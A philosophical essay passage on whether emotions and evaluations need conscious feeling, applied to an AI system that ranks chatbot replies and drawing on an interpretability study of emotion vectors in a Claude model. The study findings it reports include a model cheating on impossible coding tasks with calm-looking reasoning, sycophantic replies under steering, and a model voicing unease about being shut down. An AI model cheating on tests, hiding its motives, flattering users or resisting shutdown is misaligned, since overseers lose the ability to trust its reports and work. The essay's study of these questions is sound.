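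The tracking theorist could reply that being dangerous just is being likely to cause injury, as water just is H₂O. This reply is reasonable for danger but works less well for offensiveness. Suppose anger spread among our ancestors because it discouraged rivals from challenging them. Anger at fair criticism might have done this just as well as anger at insults. On the teleosemantic theory, anger at fair criticism would then be working properly and would be correct, although fair criticism is not offensive. A theorist could look for a more specific function, but may have to decide what is really offensive before choosing the right one.

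Defenders of phenomenal intentionality make a similar complaint about colour. Tracking theories imply that an experience of red represents something like a way of reflecting light, whereas red looks like a simple quality spread over the tomato. These defenders could add that a death seems sad to Anna in itself, not just likely to deprive her of someone's company. Tracking theorists can describe how a state comes to be about something, though perhaps not quite the right thing. Montague has no comparable explanation of how a feeling comes to present value, though she can correctly identify what it presents.

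The two theories aren't strictly incompatible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because consciousness might be some kind of tracking. Original content would then come from consciousness and, through it, from tracking.

### The king and the viceroy

Alberto Voltolini rejects both theories. In *Troubles with Phenomenal Intentionality* (2022), he asks what an experience's felt quality has to do with its being about anything. Defenders may answer that in experience the world looks a certain way, and that looking a certain way is part of the feel. Voltolini replies that if "looking a certain way" means that things seem to be a certain way, it is already a state with content, so the answer assumes what it was meant to explain. If it means only that something is present to us, it doesn't yet give us content. Vanello raises the same doubt about grief when objecting to Montague.

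Other defenders identify aboutness with a special feeling of being directed at something. Voltolini argues that this feeling probably isn't sufficient for aboutness. Phosphenes, the flashes people sometimes see when no light reaches the eye, may feel directed at something although they aren't about anything. The feeling isn't necessary either, because beliefs and desires that people aren't thinking about don't feel directed at anything, though they are still about something.

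The usual answer is that such beliefs have only derived content. *Troubles with Phenomenal Intentionality* responds by also arguing that original and derived content are not two different kinds of content. A viceroy has royal authority just as a king does, though he rules in the king's name and not in his own right. Similarly, Oedipus can now consciously crave what he has unconsciously longed for all along, so the craving and the longing seem to be about Jocasta in the same sense. It is also natural to say that in the morning Petra felt angry about the very thing she had been angry about all evening.

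This is a serious objection to the strong version of the theory, on which nothing unfelt has content. If Petra's state was about nothing on Sunday evening, she can't have had the same complaint then as on Monday morning. It is a much weaker objection to the moderate version, on which her unfelt anger could have got its content from her capacity to feel and still have been about the slight in just the same sense as her felt anger.

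Voltolini would disagree, because he thinks the contrast between original and derived content separates minds from things like sentences and pictures, not one mental state from another. On that view, Petra's anger was about the slight in its own right throughout. But the way we talk about her anger shows only that it had the same object on both days. To show that it didn't derive its content from feeling, Voltolini would need another account of where the content came from, which he leaves for later work.

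## What follows for AI systems that evaluate without feeling

Petra has felt anger many times, so her unfelt anger could have got its content from those earlier feelings. An AI system, though, might evaluate things without ever having felt anything. Some AI systems already do the evaluating. Goldstein and Levinstein mention in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that developers sometimes have other AI systems rate a large language model's answers. Whether any of these systems is conscious is an open question, but we can ask what would follow if one of them evaluated things without phenomenal consciousness.

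Suppose Tom writes to a chatbot that his dog of fourteen years died this morning and he doesn't know what to do with the dog's things. The chatbot drafts two replies. Reply A offers condolences and suggests putting the lead and bowl in a box until he feels ready to decide. Reply B lists charities that collect used dog beds. A second language model, the ranker, reads Tom's message and both drafts, and scores A 0.9 and B 0.2. Its developers trained it on people's opinions about which reply was better in each of thousands of pairs. Assume that the ranker has no conscious experience.

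### What the scores and sentences mean

The scores are about how good the replies are, at least in the way that the red band on the pharmacy thermometer is about spoiled vaccines. The developers built the ranker so that a high score would mean a good reply, and the people who run the chatbot read the scores that way. If the developers had trained it to predict which replies keep people typing longest, a score of 0.9 would have meant something else. The scores therefore have derived content, which doesn't require the ranker to be conscious.

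Suppose the ranker can also give reasons, and it writes "B is cold". Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would deny that this sentence literally means anything. Their argument starts from ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is the kind of bat used in sports. What Sita said still seems false, so her intention must help determine what she meant by "bat". They extend this to all words, because any string of letters could belong to many possible languages.

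They then argue that language models lack the necessary intentions. If so, nothing determines whether "cold" describes B's tone or its temperature. Readers give the sentence an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, as they might with an ant's trail that happened to look like writing. This still lets them learn that B is a bad reply.

None of this depends on consciousness. The intentions can be implicit links between a speaker's concepts and her words, which she may be unable to describe. On this view, a non-conscious model with such links might write meaningful sentences, but even a conscious model could not do so without them.

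One reason Hattangadi and Schoubye give for denying that models have such links is that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whatever it means. This reason is weak because, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the encoding is the same only at the start. The model converts each word into a list of numbers, and each layer then revises the list in light of the words that came before. So "cold" in a comment on a reply will usually end up with different numbers from "cold" in a weather report. They also argue that any set of such numbers allows many interpretations. That is true, but the same could be said of the activity in Sita's brain, so we need a theory of what gives any such state its content.

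The sentence could also have inherited a meaning from the text on which the developers trained the ranker. Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers, whose copies mean something although the machines intend nothing. Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that if people had written the same sentences but meant different things by them, training would have produced the same model, so the model isn't sensitive to what the sentences mean. But a photocopier would also produce the same copy whatever the original meant, and they accept that its copies have meaning. They argue more convincingly that a copier preserves an existing text, whereas a model produces new sentences. Their objection seems to affect the ranker's sentences more than its scores, since the developers did intend the scores to mean something.

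### What the ranker might represent by itself

Goldstein and Levinstein ask about a model's internal states rather than the text it produces. They review several theories of representation that don't appeal to feeling, and argue that language models meet the main condition of each. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the rules or the board. A separate program could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity alone, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity to change the state of a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which shows that the model used the information it contained about the board.

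They also argue that training is enough like natural selection to satisfy teleosemantics, because it keeps the settings that reduce a model's errors. They set aside theories on which representation depends on primitive phenomenal properties, because it is hard to say whether AI systems have such properties. They leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, because it is unclear whether the models have stable enough dispositions to act.

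If they are right, some state of the ranker could be about the replies in its own right, but it may not be about their kindness. Training selected the ranker for agreeing with the people who compared the replies. If those people tended to prefer longer replies, a ranker that gave a high score to a long, heartless reply would be working properly. The same problem came up earlier with anger at fair criticism.

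Hattangadi and Schoubye go further and say that if language models have implicit beliefs at all, those beliefs are only about statistical patterns in text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model may represent the world in order to predict text, just as Othello-GPT represented the board in order to predict moves. Similarly, representing what would comfort Tom may be the best way to predict which reply people would prefer. Researchers could use the methods they applied to Othello-GPT to test whether the ranker does this.

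### What Montague's and Mitchell's views imply

Nothing appears to the ranker, so the dog's death doesn't appear sad to it. If the constitution claim is true, this is because the ranker has no feeling that could make the death appear sad. Like Commander Data, it also lacks a phenomenal grasp of sadness. Kriegel would agree that the death doesn't appear sad to the ranker, and so would Deonna and Teroni, though they describe the missing feeling differently. All this follows from the assumption that the ranker isn't conscious, so we don't need to examine the ranker to know it.

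The reactive theory holds that awareness of value comes before the emotion. If that is right, the ranker could have more in common with people. People would first appraise a death as a loss without feeling anything, and only then grieve. The ranker might do something like that initial appraisal.

Simon Frith suggested that evaluating events might not require any experience, and that a non-conscious machine might even do it more efficiently. Montague replied on The Brains Blog, "I don't think a non-conscious machine has any thought content at all." She added that if Data had no phenomenology of any kind, he would only look like a thinking machine. On her view, the ranker has no thoughts about Tom, his dog or the two replies, although its scores can still have derived content.

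She introduces the remark by saying that she and Frith may disagree about the nature of consciousness and its relation to intentionality. The remark doesn't rely on any claim about emotion. It would apply equally if the ranker were retrained to sort messages into English and Spanish, a task that has nothing to do with value. It wouldn't apply to the doctor Varis, who has conscious thoughts but no emotions. So someone could accept everything she says about grief and still think that a non-conscious ranker represents one reply as kinder than another.

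Mitchell's thesis has even less bearing on the ranker. It is about emotional experience, and he doesn't claim that only felt attitudes can represent value, so it leaves open whether a machine could evaluate without consciousness.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for internal states connected with emotion in one of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer Claude models have since overtaken. They had the model write stories on 100 topics about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and told it never to name the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions together. They then removed patterns that also occurred in neutral text. They call the resulting characteristic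 pattern for each emotion an emotion vector.

Tom's message was one of twelve in the test. The "sad" and "loving" vectors were both active just before the model began its reply. The "loving" vector was active at that point for all twelve messages.

The researchers also tested whether the vectors affected the model's choices. They asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and rated each activity by how often the model preferred it, using the Elo system from chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then repeated the test with steering, which meant adding a vector to the model's activations as it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

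Adding the "loving" vector also made the model more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and subtracting it made the model harsher. One user wrote that their late grandfather communicated with them by flickering the lights. Without any steering, the "loving" vector was strongly active while the model acknowledged the comfort the user found in this, and less active while it explained that brains are good at finding patterns. A ranker with similar vectors might overrate a reply telling Tom that his dog was sending him signs.

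These experiments provide some evidence about functional content. Steering shows that the vectors help produce the model's answers, which their correlation with emotional situations alone would not show. Altering Othello-GPT's activity similarly showed that it used its information about the board.

It is less clear that the vectors represent value. Sofroniew and colleagues describe them as representations of emotion concepts, and representing sadness is different from representing a death as sad. When Tom's message activates the "sad" vector, the vector could concern his feelings, the tone of the coming reply, or the death itself. Another message, in which a cheerful user reports taking Tylenol, feeling great and wanting more, helps to separate these possibilities. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active while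 the model was still processing the user's message. The user expressed no terror, so the researchers take the vector to reflect the model's assessment of the situation. This comes close to representing the dose as dangerous, though the model might instead be representing how people react to news of an overdose.

Even if the vectors represent value, steering can't show that value appears to the model through a feeling. Suppose two models have the same internal organisation, but only one of them feels anything. Adding the "hostile" vector would lower the ratings of activities by the same amount in both. Some philosophers think such a pair is impossible, because they hold that any system with the right functional organisation is conscious. They could treat the experiments as evidence about feeling, but only after specifying the right organisation and showing that the model has it. Sofroniew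 and colleagues do neither, and they say their results don't show that the model has any subjective experience.

They do say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of people under the influence of an emotion. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, reject even this description. They object that emotions reorganise how a person processes things. When people are afraid, for example, their attention narrows and they decide faster, and these changes last for a while. They think Claude's vectors only influence its output, as any other feature of a conversation would. They don't object that the model lacks conscious feeling, because they think an emotion could occur without it. They also allow that a group of people can have a collective emotion, since a threat can focus the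 whole group's attention, and that a future language model might have emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues concede part of this. They found no emotional state that persisted in the model's activity, and the same emotion vectors became active for the user, the model's own character and people in stories. Goldenberg and Gross also write that the model's attention does not narrow, but the experiments they discuss didn't measure this. They point out that the structure of the model's computation is fixed. However, the weight a language model gives each earlier word varies with the text, so an emotion vector could in principle affect that weight.

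They also argue that the vectors are too consistent to be emotions. Brain-imaging studies haven't found a distinct, reliable pattern for each human emotion, so they think a stable "fear" vector is more likely to be a concept of fear. This may well be right, but the same consistency supports the view that the vectors represent something. Grzankowski proposed looking for a stable representation of danger that various mental processes could use, and a model could have one without having anything like fear.

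### Moral judgement without experience

A ranker may also have to judge conduct. Suppose another user asks whether it was wrong to have her neighbour's dog put down without telling him. Some philosophers doubt that anything without experience could make a moral judgement. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that something without experience could. Semler imagines a team that builds a robot that has every ability needed for moral agency but isn't conscious, and asks whether the robot would still be a moral agent.

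Moral agents need moral concepts and concepts such as pain. The robot wouldn't know what pain feels like, but it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations, and points out that when people think about someone else's pain, they also use a concept of pain that doesn't depend on feeling it themselves.

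Rodogno disagrees, because he thinks people fully understand "morally wrong" only through moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks these emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She can't grasp why a colour is calming, since that depends on how it looks. Semler replies that she can still learn that blue calms people, and might even work out that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. Saying she has no concept of red would therefore set too high a standard for having one. This reply is convincing about having a concept, but Rodogno could still be right about what it takes to understand one fully.

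Purves, Jenkins and Strawser object that nobody can turn morality into a set of rules, so nobody can program a machine to make moral judgements. As Semler points out, they mention "phenomenal quality" as a plausible requirement for moral judgement but don't claim that consciousness is necessary. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves later made the stronger claim that robots can't act for reasons because they aren't conscious. Semler answers that if the problem is the lack of rules, it concerns programming rather than consciousness. The ranker's developers trained it on examples instead of writing rules about kindness, so the objection about rules has little force against it.

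Moral understanding requires more than using concepts correctly. Semler borrows Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. If Tom's dog had only gone missing, suggesting that he put the lead in a box would be hurtful, because it would imply that the dog wasn't coming back. A ranker that lowered A's score and explained why would have shown some of these abilities, and none of them obviously requires experience.

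Carissa Véliz replies that moral agents must at least have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, even if they haven't felt every kind. Semler answers that people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they can't imagine what its suffering is like. That example doesn't really answer Véliz, because these people have all suffered themselves. Semler admits that such examples involve conscious people and that the case for moral understanding without any consciousness is partly speculative. Semler intends the argument at least to shift the burden of proof, and it does show that Véliz needs to explain what a little experience of pain adds to everything the robot already knows.

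The argument about belief has a similar gap. To show that beliefs don't have to be conscious, Semler gives the example of Kaitlyn, whose belief that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything. But Kaitlyn also has conscious thoughts, and a defender of phenomenal intentionality can say that her belief gets its content from them. So Semler assumes, in effect, that Montague's general theory of content is false. Semler's argument conflicts much less with Montague's theory of emotion, and Semler accepts that the robot would lack the first-personal side of moral concepts. A philosopher could consistently hold both that value appears to people only through feeling and that a robot without feelings could understand why an act was wrong.

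### Why skill doesn't decide the question

Suppose the ranker agrees with experienced bereavement counsellors 95 times out of 100. That would be a good reason to use it, but we still wouldn't know which of the kinds of content or understanding discussed so far it has. It might favour replies that begin with condolences, since most kind replies do. The developers could test this with a reply that begins "I'm so sorry" and then says it was only a dog. If the ranker gave this reply a low score, and kept doing well as the cases became stranger, it would be harder to deny that the ranker contains information about kindness.

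But more success of this sort wouldn't help show that the system feels anything. The tests measure whether its scores are right, and Montague and Semler can agree that they are. Semler would take a wide enough range of successes as evidence of moral understanding, while Montague would say that a non-conscious ranker only appears to understand. More successes wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about what success amounts to. Failure wouldn't show that the system feels nothing either, since a friend of Tom's who has grieved for a dog of her own may still send him something clumsy.

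We can't tell whether a language model feels anything just by asking it. It learns from the writing of people who have feelings, so it could describe grief well whether or not it had ever felt any. Its answers about itself also change with training. Sofroniew and colleagues asked two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 how it felt about the possibility that Anthropic would stop running it. The version from before the final stages of training answered that it had no personal desires or fears about its existence. The finished version answered that if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

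A model's text also doesn't always reveal the internal states that influence it. The researchers gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly, and found that adding the "desperate" vector made it much more likely to cheat. In one case it cheated while its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation. So an emotion vector could have affected the ranker's scores even if its explanation was calm, and a distressed explanation wouldn't show that the ranker was distressed.
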